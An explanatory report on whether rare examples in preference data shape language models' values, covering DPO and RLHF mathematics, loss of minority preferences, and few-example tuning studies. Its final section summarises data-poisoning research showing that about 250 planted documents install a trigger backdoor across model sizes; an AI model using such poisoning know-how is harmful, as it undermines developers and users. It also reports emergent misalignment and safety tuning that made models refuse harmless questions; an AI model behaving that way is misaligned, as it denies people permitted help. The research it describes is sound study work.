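# Do Rare Examples in Preference Data Shape a Model's Values as Much as Common Ones?

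## What does it mean for a rare example to matter as much as a common one?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers build one in two broad phases. First, the model learns from an enormous body of existing text. Then, in post-training, it learns from much smaller sets of examples that people or other models have prepared to show what a good answer looks like. Preference data is used in this second phase and consists of preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

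Preference data covers some situations much more than others. A dataset may hold thousands of requests for code and a few dozen questions from grieving people. Developers often assume that whatever appears most often in the data shapes the model most, and they use this assumption to decide which examples to collect and which to remove. Whether the assumption holds depends on the evidence and on what "rare" and "matter" mean. Each word has several meanings, and an example can be rare, or matter, in one sense but not in another.

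### One prompt through the training stages

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude AI models should behave, discusses a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic does not want Claude to reply automatically that nothing could have helped. Claude could instead point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time. Suppose a user's cat died of an infection that a vet could have treated a week earlier, and the user asks, "Could I have saved her?" An honest answer would gently admit that an earlier visit might have helped, since denying it would be comforting but false.

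In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to predict each next token better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI published in full. Given the message about the cat, a model at this stage continues it as similar text on the web might, perhaps with more of the same forum post, a condolence, or an advertisement for pet insurance. How often something appears in the data matters a good deal here, which is part of the reason for the later stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should have information about the misconception but should not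 assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Somebody writes the honest answer to the cat question, and training makes each word of that answer more likely after that prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using about 13,000 prompts and repeating the set 16 times. The eventual result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

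Preference pairs add a comparison. The model, which can now answer questions, writes several replies about the cat, and a human labeler marks the honest one as chosen and the comforting one as rejected. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking produced multiple pairs.

Developers then train a reward model on these verdicts to score answers. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the honest answer scores higher than the comforting one. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes a new answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. The labelers' verdict on the cat question affects the language model only through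 these scores, and the reward model also scores answers to questions that no labeler saw. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the honest answer relative to the comforting one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes the practical advantage that the model does not need to generate new answers during training.

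The rejected answer matters too. When Ettinger and colleagues further fine-tuned a development version of Olmo 3 on the chosen answers alone, its average on a set of knowledge, reasoning and coding tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same sort of chosen answers, each paired with a worse one from a much smaller model, raised the average to 72.9. These tests measure skill and provide little evidence about values, but the results suggest that anyone counting examples in preference data should count contrasts between answers, since the model may learn nothing new from a good answer on its own.

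Current pipelines are longer and messier than this sequence. Olmo 3 models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which programs check many of the answers, for instance in mathematics and code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that production teams rarely run the RLHF pipeline just once, because they keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. A rare example may therefore become common in the next round.

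### How researchers measure a value

In this report, a value is a stable tendency in how a model answers questions that call for judgement. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these questions from factual ones by contrasting whether a country should stop immigration with what the current rate of immigration is.

Their method is typical. They took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, the death penalty and climate action. The model under study answered each question five times, because its answers can vary between samples. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these probabilities over the five answers, and then over the 50 questions, gives three numbers per topic that add up to one. A result of 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose would mean a clear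 lean towards support. Two of the researchers checked 100 classified answers by hand and reported 92% agreement. The same method could measure honesty towards the bereaved by sampling five answers to each of 50 questions from grieving users, using a classifier to label each answer honest, evasive or false, and averaging the results.

One honest reply about the cat is a behaviour, and isn't enough to show that the model values honesty. The model may have memorised that reply, and may still tell the next user, whose father ignored a chest pain, that no doctor could have helped. Style habits are also distinct from values, because a model can open with condolences, keep paragraphs short and write warmly whether or not its answer about the cat is honest. The practical test is to vary the wording and the situation, keep the style constant if possible, and check whether the model still answers honestly.

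That distinction is hard to maintain in real data. Bhatia and colleagues classified the relevant examples in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that 72.3% were neutral. When they looked more closely at 500 of the neutral ones, they found that 62% were refusals to engage with the question. Models they fine-tuned on WildChat also gave more neutral answers, and some of that apparent neutrality may be a habit of declining. They also found that the chosen and rejected answers in two popular preference datasets differ mostly in things like length and tone, and hardly at all in stance, so a dataset can contain far fewer lessons about values than pairs.

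### Rare in what sense?

A preference dataset might have 10,000 pairs, of which 100 concern honesty to a grieving user and the rest cover topics such as code, recipes, homework and travel. If labelers chose the honest answer in all 100, honesty in grief is a rare topic on which labelers agree.

Suppose the labelers split instead, with 70 pairs favouring the honest answer and 30 the comforting one. Those 30 pairs reflect a minority preference, the less common verdict where people disagree about the same prompt. The other 70 pairs, on nearly identical prompts, train the model in the opposite direction, which did not happen with the unanimous 100. A minority preference can also concern a common topic. If 4,000 pairs compare long answers with short ones, and 1,000 of them favour the long answer, that preference is in the minority but still has ten times as many pairs as the whole grief topic.

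Disagreement on this scale is common. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of their disagreements will have come from carelessness or close calls and others from real differences in values, but a preference pair alone does not show which. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* that reducing conflicting judgements to one training signal may obscure the differences in values behind them.

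Rarity can also mean either a low count or a low share. The grief pairs have a count of 100 and a share of 1%. Adding 90,000 pairs about code leaves the count at 100 but cuts the share to 0.1%. This would change nothing for the grieving user if what the model learns depends on count, but most of the lesson would disappear if it depends on share. In a large dataset, a type of example can have a small share and still have a high count. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data holds 260,000 pairs, of which 10,000 are conversations of several turns. Those conversations make up under 4% of the data, but there are as many of them as there are pairs in the whole imaginary dataset.

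In a study by Sencar and colleagues, seven experts spent about a year preparing answers in line with a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. The team mixed about 2,800 of these examples into 2.94 million SFT examples, or roughly 0.1%, and 5,400 preference pairs into a total of 195,000, or 2.8%. Three of the experts then judged the resulting models blind on 150 new questions. The model with the added SFT examples won 51.3% of the judgements against the model without them and lost 14.4%. When the preference pairs were added as well, the new model won 28.0% against the model with only the SFT examples added and lost 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The preference pairs therefore had less effect than the SFT examples, even though there were about twice as many of them and they made up a nearly thirty times larger share of their dataset.

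The comparison is imperfect. The model had already learned from the SFT examples when it was trained on the pairs, which largely reused the same questions. The judges had also led the data work, and they often disagreed about individual answers. But one example in a thousand was evidently enough to change how the model answered. Neither the number of examples in a set nor its share of the data would alone have predicted which set had more effect.

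Even how rare an example is depends on whether we count pairs or prompts. The 5,386 pairs in that study come from 2,243 prompts. A labeler who ranks nine answers to one prompt produces 36 pairs, so the 100 grief pairs might describe 100 different losses or about three. Grouping pairs by prompt also affects training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

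### Matter in what sense?

Suppose all 100 grief pairs favour honesty, as in the earlier version, and the model answers grieving users honestly 40% of the time before training on the pairs and 80% of the time afterwards. All the figures here are invented.

The effect of one example is how far a single pair moves that percentage. Suppose a grief pair moves it by 0.2 points on average and any other pair by 0.002 points. By this reading, a rare example matters a hundred times as much as a common one. Researchers estimate such effects with influence functions, which are formulas for what would change if one example had slightly more or less weight.

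The total effect of one kind of example is the sum of what its examples contribute. The 100 grief pairs contribute 20 points, and the other 9,900 pairs, at 0.002 points each, contribute 19.8. By this measure, the rare kind matters about as much as everything else combined. This is a much weaker claim than saying that each grief pair matters a hundred times as much as each of the others, though both claims rest on the same numbers.

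Deletion means removing the 100 grief pairs, retraining from the same starting point, and measuring again. Subtraction gives an estimate of 60%, but the retrained model might reach 78% because some of the remaining pairs reward honesty about test results, debts, or a bad first novel. Without the grief pairs, the model has more false comfort left to correct, so each of those other pairs moves the percentage further than before. Deletion would then lower the percentage by only two points, and by this measure the grief pairs hardly matter.

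The retrained model could just as easily drop to 30%, below where it began, if the remaining pairs mostly reward warmth and agreement. The grief pairs would then look indispensable. The sign of the effect also flips for the 30 dissenting pairs in the split version, since deleting them should make the model more honest.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone cleaning a dataset needs to know what deleting examples would change. Someone tracing where a behaviour came from will start with the influence of single examples, and may be surprised when removing the strongest ones changes little. The claim that rare examples matter as much as common ones can be true for the first purpose and false for the second, even for the same model and dataset.

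These percentages all come from answers to grieving users, so they don't show whether the same 100 pairs affect the model's answers on other topics. The pairs might leave its answers about immigration unchanged, or they might make it franker about everything.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on bad behaviour in one narrow domain. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on coding tasks where the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. When the model was then asked open questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Every answer in the training set contained insecure code, so the experiment alone doesn't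 show what happens when such examples are rare.

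## How do the training objectives weigh a rare or minority preference?

Training computes a loss for each preference pair, a number that is large when the model ranks the two answers wrongly, and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Each pair counts equally in that average, so 9,900 pairs about code and recipes start with 99 times the influence of 100 pairs about grief. That ratio changes during training because a pair has less influence once the model ranks it correctly.

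### How hard each pair pulls

Reward models and DPO both rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into the chance that one competitor beats another. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a labeler picks A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. When the labeler chose A, the loss for the pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

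DPO keeps this loss but has no separate scores. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the score with a quantity that they could calculate from the language model itself, namely how much likelier an answer has become since training began. Write π for the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ for the probability under the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting point. The gap between the scores becomes the margin

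m = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

and the loss is −log σ(m). The setting β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Each training step then changes the weights in proportion to

β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)]

The bracketed term is the direction that makes A more likely and B less likely. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, which is larger when the model ranks the pair more wrongly. A pair with a margin of −2, which the model ranks the wrong way, has a weight of 0.88. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's text degenerated.

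At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the common pairs then reach a margin of 4 while the grief pairs, which resemble little else in the data, are still at 0. Each grief pair now has about 28 times the weight of each common one, and the 100 grief pairs' share of the total weight has risen from 1% to 22%. If the common pairs then reached a margin of 6 while the grief pairs stayed at 0, that share would rise to two thirds.

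SFT has a similar correction, since training on a word that the model already gives a probability near 1 barely changes its parameters. Repetition therefore has diminishing returns in both methods. In a toy version of DPO where each pair raises the margin on its own topic by a tenth of the pair's weight, 100 pairs bring the margin to about 2.2, and 10,000 pairs bring it to about 6.9, roughly three times as high.

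However, a low weight doesn't guarantee that the model gives the chosen answer. The margin measures change from the reference model, which may have given the wrong answer a much higher probability. Suppose the reference model made the comforting reply about the cat e^40 times as likely as the honest one. This can easily happen with long texts, because their probabilities are products of hundreds of small numbers. With β = 0.1, the margin reaches 4 when the two replies become equally likely. By then, the pair has already lost 96% of its initial weight.

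Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found this problem in practice when they tested how often models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. After adjusting for length, one DPO-trained model, Zephyr-7B, did so for 54% of the pairs in a test set. Perfect optimisation would typically have reached about 98%. DPO rarely corrected a ranking that the reference model had wrong.

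### When labelers disagree about one prompt

The split version of the grief data is simplest to analyze if all 100 pairs compare the same two answers to the same prompt. Seventy labelers chose honesty and 30 chose comfort. Each majority pair pushes the margin up with a weight of σ(−m), and each minority pair pushes it down with a weight of σ(m). These pushes balance when 70 × σ(−m) = 30 × σ(m), which gives σ(m) = 0.7. At that point each minority pair has a weight of 0.7 and each majority pair a weight of 0.3, so a single minority pair pushes on the margin more than twice as hard as a single majority pair.

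A reward model trained on these pairs reproduces the split exactly, with a score gap of log(70/30), or about 0.85. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that a single reward model trained on several groups fits the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's size. The size of the score gap preserves some information about the minority, but the majority's answer scores higher for everybody. In the paper's tests with simulated annotators, the reward model predicted a group's choices 70% of the time when two groups were equally large, 49% when the other group was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large.

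The next stage of RLHF does more damage. It looks for the model that maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of log[π(y)/π₀(y)], and it grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. For a fixed prompt, the derivative of the objective with respect to each answer's probability must be zero:

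r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing the result for A by the result for B removes the constants. If a fraction p of labelers prefer A, the reward gap is log[p/(1 − p)], and so

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training thus raises the labelers' odds to the power 1/β. Chen and colleagues derive the same formula for both RLHF and DPO, as do Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Slocum and colleagues note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which is about 58, so the model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.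 The table applies the formula to other cases, assuming that the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

| Labelers' split | Majority answer at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The effect of a few labels therefore depends on how evenly the labels are split. At β = 0.1, switching ten labels in a hundred to favor the honest answer, so that its support rises from 45% to 55%, raises its share of the model's replies from 12% to 88%. With an 80/20 split, deleting all 20 minority labels would change fewer than one reply in a million, even though each had four times the gradient weight of a majority label at the end of training.

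In the unanimous version of the grief data, by contrast, all 100 pairs push the margin in the same direction, so it can keep growing for as long as training continues. The formula depends on how the verdicts on a prompt split, not on the number of pairs about it or their share of the dataset. Given enough training, a model could learn honesty in grief as fully from 100 unanimous pairs among 100,000 as from the same pairs among 10,000. A minority preference can disappear even when it accounts for 40% of the verdicts, and adding a million more verdicts with the same 60/40 split would not bring it back.

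This contrast assumes that the model can fit each topic separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a miniature model that can't, because it has three possible answers and only one adjustable parameter. Raising that parameter makes the first answer likelier and the second, which is the best, less likely. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first answer and the worst one, DPO cut the best answer's probability from a third to 0.21, the lowest of the three. With ten comparisons of each kind, the best answer rose to 0.48. The common comparisons overrode the rare ones because both depended on the same parameter, even though nobody had disagreed about any pair. A large language model has billions of parameters and so has much more room to fit topics separately, though related topics still share some parameters.

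Real datasets also rarely contain the same pair with conflicting labels. Most either have one labeler per pair or, as Chen and colleagues point out, release only the aggregated label. If developers take a majority vote on each pair, the 40% minority's labels are removed before training starts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) compared the "helpful" and "harmless" parts of HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and found no pairs with reversed labels and only 0.86% overlap in prompts. Conflicts in such data mostly arise between similar prompts, so their effect depends on how much the model generalizes from one prompt to another.

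### Preference collapse

The table assumed a neutral reference model. Suppose instead that the reference model gives the majority's answer 99% of the time, and that 40% of labelers prefer the minority's answer. Even at β = 1, where training doesn't amplify the labelers' odds, the minority's answer ends up with a probability of 0.7%. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, it stays at zero whatever the labelers prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-total loss of a minority preference "preference collapse". In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, they prove that it can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

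A reference model that strongly favours one answer can also outweigh the majority's preference. If it gives the honest answer only 1% of the time and 70% of labelers favour honesty, training at β = 1 raises that answer's probability to 2.3%. At β = 0.1 the probability reaches 98%, but the 30% who preferred a comforting answer have almost no effect. A developer who adjusts β alone has to choose between keeping the reference model's bias and amplifying the majority's preference.

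To see how lopsided reference models are, Xiao and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, on HH-RLHF. They generated two random answers to each prompt and calculated the reference model's probability of giving one rather than the other. These probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more evenly spread. They then measured the KL divergence between the finished models' preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. With β = 1, the divergence after standard RLHF was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.17 for OPT-1.3B.

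These figures are limited evidence about a model's values. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length explains much of the clustering, since longer texts have lower probabilities. A model can also express the same opinion in many ways, so a low probability for one text doesn't mean the model no longer expresses the opinion.

*ARMOR* (2026) explains that the form of KL divergence used to keep a model close to its reference penalises the model for producing answers that were unlikely under the reference, but not for dropping answers that were likely. If preferences split 60/40 between two answers that the reference model gave equally often, always giving the majority's answer adds 0.69 to the divergence, a penalty of 0.07 at β = 0.1, but raises the expected reward by 0.20. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified learning problem,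 in which the penalty pulls back strongly only after the probability of the best answers has fallen exponentially.

Researchers disagree about why minority views are lost. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The mathematics mostly supports the second explanation for the amplification of majority preferences, because without the penalty, a 51/49 split produces the majority's answer every time. The penalty does, however, cause the model to inherit bias from the reference model.

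All these formulas describe the end point of perfect training, which real training doesn't reach. The Zephyr result suggests that real training can stop far short of it, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early reduces the bias. Experiments with trained models still show the predicted drift. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on film reviews with one simulated group that wanted positive text and another that wanted short text. With an 80/20 mix, the trained model wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short.

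Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied values more directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to defer to a team leader or argue back. For each of six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism, they trained models towards one side using a few hundred questions. Under SFT, after training on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training questions.

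The models also gradually lost the ability to answer from the other side's perspective. When Dierking and colleagues told them to answer as a collectivist would, for example, they increasingly gave the individualist answer, and usually they could no longer identify which answer was the collectivist one. RLHF and DPO had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of ability worse. The training data was one-sided, so the experiment doesn't directly test a 60/40 split. But it suggests that if amplification makes the training signal nearly one-sided, users who state a minority view may still receive the majority's answer. At least in Llama-3.1, a short round of training on identifying each side's answer restored the ability from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default.

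### Repairs and what they cost

Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to −log π(y). The optimal model then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 60/40 split stays 60/40. But the unrestricted bonus rewarded variety among all strings of text, most of which are nonsense. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is low for fluent text, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. They therefore restricted the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

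This version, called preference matching, cut Llama-2-7B's divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, and OPT-1.3B's from 1.16 to 0.68 at β = 0.1. Llama's improvement at β = 0.1 was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Llama's perplexity at β = 1 rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and both models' answers more than doubled in length. Llama's output also became less varied, as measured by entropy. The method brings the model closer to the reward model, so it does little for any group whose preferences the reward model misjudges.

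Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two components. One, weighted by α, rewards variety in the model's answers, and the other, weighted by β, keeps those answers plausible under the reference model. The labelers' odds are then raised to the power 1/α, so a developer can soften the majority's advantage without holding the model closer to its starting point. In tests on versions of Mistral-7B, the method produced more varied answers for a given loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make output more random. It also improved the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy. With 128 attempts per problem, it beat standard DPO by 10% on hard grade-school maths problems, but standard DPO did better on easy and medium ones.

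Setting α to 1 would restore exact proportions, but quality declined well before that point, and Slocum and colleagues recommend a compromise. For example, with a neutral reference model, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 would turn a 60/40 split into 88/12 instead of the 98/2 produced at 0.1, which is closer to the original split but still far from it.

Both methods take their proportions from the labelers. Dierking and colleagues' method instead lets the developer set a target for how often each perspective should appear, and penalises departures from it. With this added penalty, any perspective included in the target keeps some probability, however weak the KL penalty becomes. In two preliminary tests on a Llama 3 model, the method pushed the model towards one side of a rewarded dimension while bringing its stances on another dimension closer to the target. The method requires someone to decide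 what the target should be, and it relies on other language models to judge which prompts are relevant and what stance each answer takes.

Another option is to stop averaging the labelers. Chakraborty and colleagues sort people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best fits their choices and then retraining the reward models. They then train the language model to improve the result for whichever group is currently worst off. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model and two simulated groups, GPT-4 judged answers by each group's criteria. After ordinary RLHF on a 10-to-1 mix, the trained model's answers beat the original's only 45% of the time by the minority's criteria. The new method raised that win rate to 60%, and the majority's rose slightly, from 55% to 57.5%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little. The method also protects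 a group of ten people as much as a group of ten thousand, which is desirable when the group is a religious minority but less so when it is a few labelers who want dangerous advice.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also trained separate reward models. Prediction accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9% with separate ones, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. These results are weak evidence about minorities because the 60 simulated raters formed three equal groups and the single reward model did worse than chance. The researchers did not use the reward models to train a language model.

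Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, would go further and adapt the model to each user through stored preferences, small sets of added weights or information in the prompt. She cites gains of 15 to 30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks. She also acknowledges that personalisation could trap users in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes safety limits that apply to everyone. These limits matter in a case like grief, where a user might always prefer the comforting falsehood. The developer of a model that learns from that user's reactions would have to decide whether users may switch off honesty.

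Any fix that protects minority verdicts also protects labeling mistakes. Slocum and colleagues point out that labelers disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons and that much of this disagreement is probably random error, which favouring the majority would usefully filter out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many verdicts on questions of value don't express a real preference, because people answer such questions even when they have no settled view. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so which side is the minority on those prompts depends on whose answers the developer keeps.

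## How few examples are enough, and does their share of the data matter?

In theory, 100 unanimous examples can teach a model as much in a large dataset as in a small one, if training lasts long enough. In experiments, however, the number needed depends on what the examples teach and on what the rest of the data teaches about the same thing.

### Eighty texts and a few hundred refusals

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried to make the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 match positions they had chosen on eight sensitive subjects, such as opposing unhealthy standards of beauty and treating attractiveness as subjective. They wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten of the questions were on subjects the model handled badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?".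 The other 70 covered topics like history, science and government policy, and the researchers checked that those answers also fitted their positions.

They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these texts. To find out whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they trained control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. Human raters then scored answers to new questions on the sensitive subjects from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The values-trained models did significantly better than both the originals and the controls, and the benefit grew with model size. An automatic scorer also rated their answers less toxic. The largest control model came between the original and the values-trained model, so good prose accounted for some of the improvement.

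On most standard tests, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's. The side effects appeared in the words the models associated with different groups. Given the start of a sentence about women, the original models tended to produce words for motherhood and anatomy, while the values-trained models tended to produce "independent", but also "tomboy". For Jewish people, "intelligence" replaced several derogatory words, which is kinder but still a stereotype.

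The 80 texts were the whole fine-tuning set, so no other data in that round of training could dilute their effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) instead mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe reply, usually a refusal. Harmful answers became less frequent or less severe with as few as 100 examples, or 0.5% of the data. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 2% to 5%, reduced harm substantially without a measurable loss of general ability. The LIMA study made a similar case that year for using small, carefully chosen sets to train general instruction-following.

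Too many safety examples caused a different problem. With 2,000, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless test questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". It had apparently learned in part to refuse anything that looked dangerous, which is closer to a habit than a value. Safety examples phrased as questions also gave less protection against harmful requests phrased as commands. Even the model without any safety examples gave safe answers when the researchers asked its opinion of a hateful claim, but it would still write an argument for the claim when told to, so testing only its opinions would have missed the problem.

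Bianchi and colleagues kept the number of ordinary instructions at 20,000 throughout, so the number of added examples and their share of the data rose together. We can't tell from the results which one mattered.

### How low the count can go

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found even lower counts in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where they searched for the smallest number of SFT examples that would give a model traits such as hopelessness or sycophancy. Fourteen examples raised hopelessness to 5% on an AI judge's scale, 16 raised it to 40%, and 18 raised it past 80%. Sycophancy reached 5% with only two examples but also needed 18 to reach 80%.

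These counts may not hold when the training is repeated. When Roe and colleagues used a new random seed, which changes the chance elements of a run, the trait often failed to appear. Eighteen examples can be enough, but a developer couldn't rely on that few.

In the same study, preference pairs changed the model more slowly than SFT did. After one round of DPO on 100 pairs, with the trait in every chosen answer, two of the traits were still at about the original model's level. The researchers then ran further rounds of 40 to 160 pairs, each time preferring the newest model's answers to the original model's. The two traits grew from round to round, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting each round from the original model mostly prevented this. The first round made only one pass through its pairs, so longer training might have narrowed the gap with SFT. A developer who keeps updating one model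 on user feedback could build up a strong trait even if each set of feedback is too small to produce it alone.

Repetition can also make up for a lack of distinct examples. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, on stories about human helpers. Helpers from elite universities had one marker trait and other helpers had another, and the researchers swapped the two markers in half of the runs. After one pass over 7,216 stories, the model adopted the elite helpers' marker in 44.7% of test conversations and the other marker in 13.0%. Three passes over 2,800 stories raised these figures to 65.1% and 22.7%, with slightly more training updates (about 525 against 451). When the researchers made a single pass with a learning rate five times higher and a larger batch size, the difference between the markers almost disappeared.

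Researchers who train a model's character as a whole tend to use far more data. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a three-stage recipe for training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution. The first stage uses 13,000 to 14,300 synthetic documents. The second is SFT on 5,104 question-and-answer pairs, of which 2,052 (40%) are about the constitution and the rest about mathematics and code. The third is 60 steps of reinforcement learning. The constitution pairs alone are about 25 times as numerous as Solaiman and Dennison's texts. The researchers chose to use this much data, but a smaller set might also have worked.

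### Testing count against share

To separate the effects of count and share, an experiment has to hold one fixed while changing the other. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. An attacker might install one by planting documents in the training data. Their main experiment trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

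They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best amount of data for a model's size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, and they trained each version with three random seeds, making 72 models.

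The backdoor worked in every combination with 250 documents and in none with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Text was noticeably garbled at a rise of 50, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. If a fixed share had been necessary, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents. The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had trained on similar numbers of planted documents.

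Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset some of the dilution. But the result also held when the same model was trained on different amounts of data. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted examples of a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number the model had seen.

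The exception was that the model had to see more planted examples before the backdoor worked when many of them were packed into the same batch. A batch is a group of examples that training processes together: it averages the weight changes computed from each example and applies the result once. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive gradient steps (separate adjustments of the weights) on batches that contain planted examples. Fifty examples in one batch largely repeat one another because they all act on the same version of the model, whereas examples spread over 50 batches can each add to what the model learned from the earlier ones.

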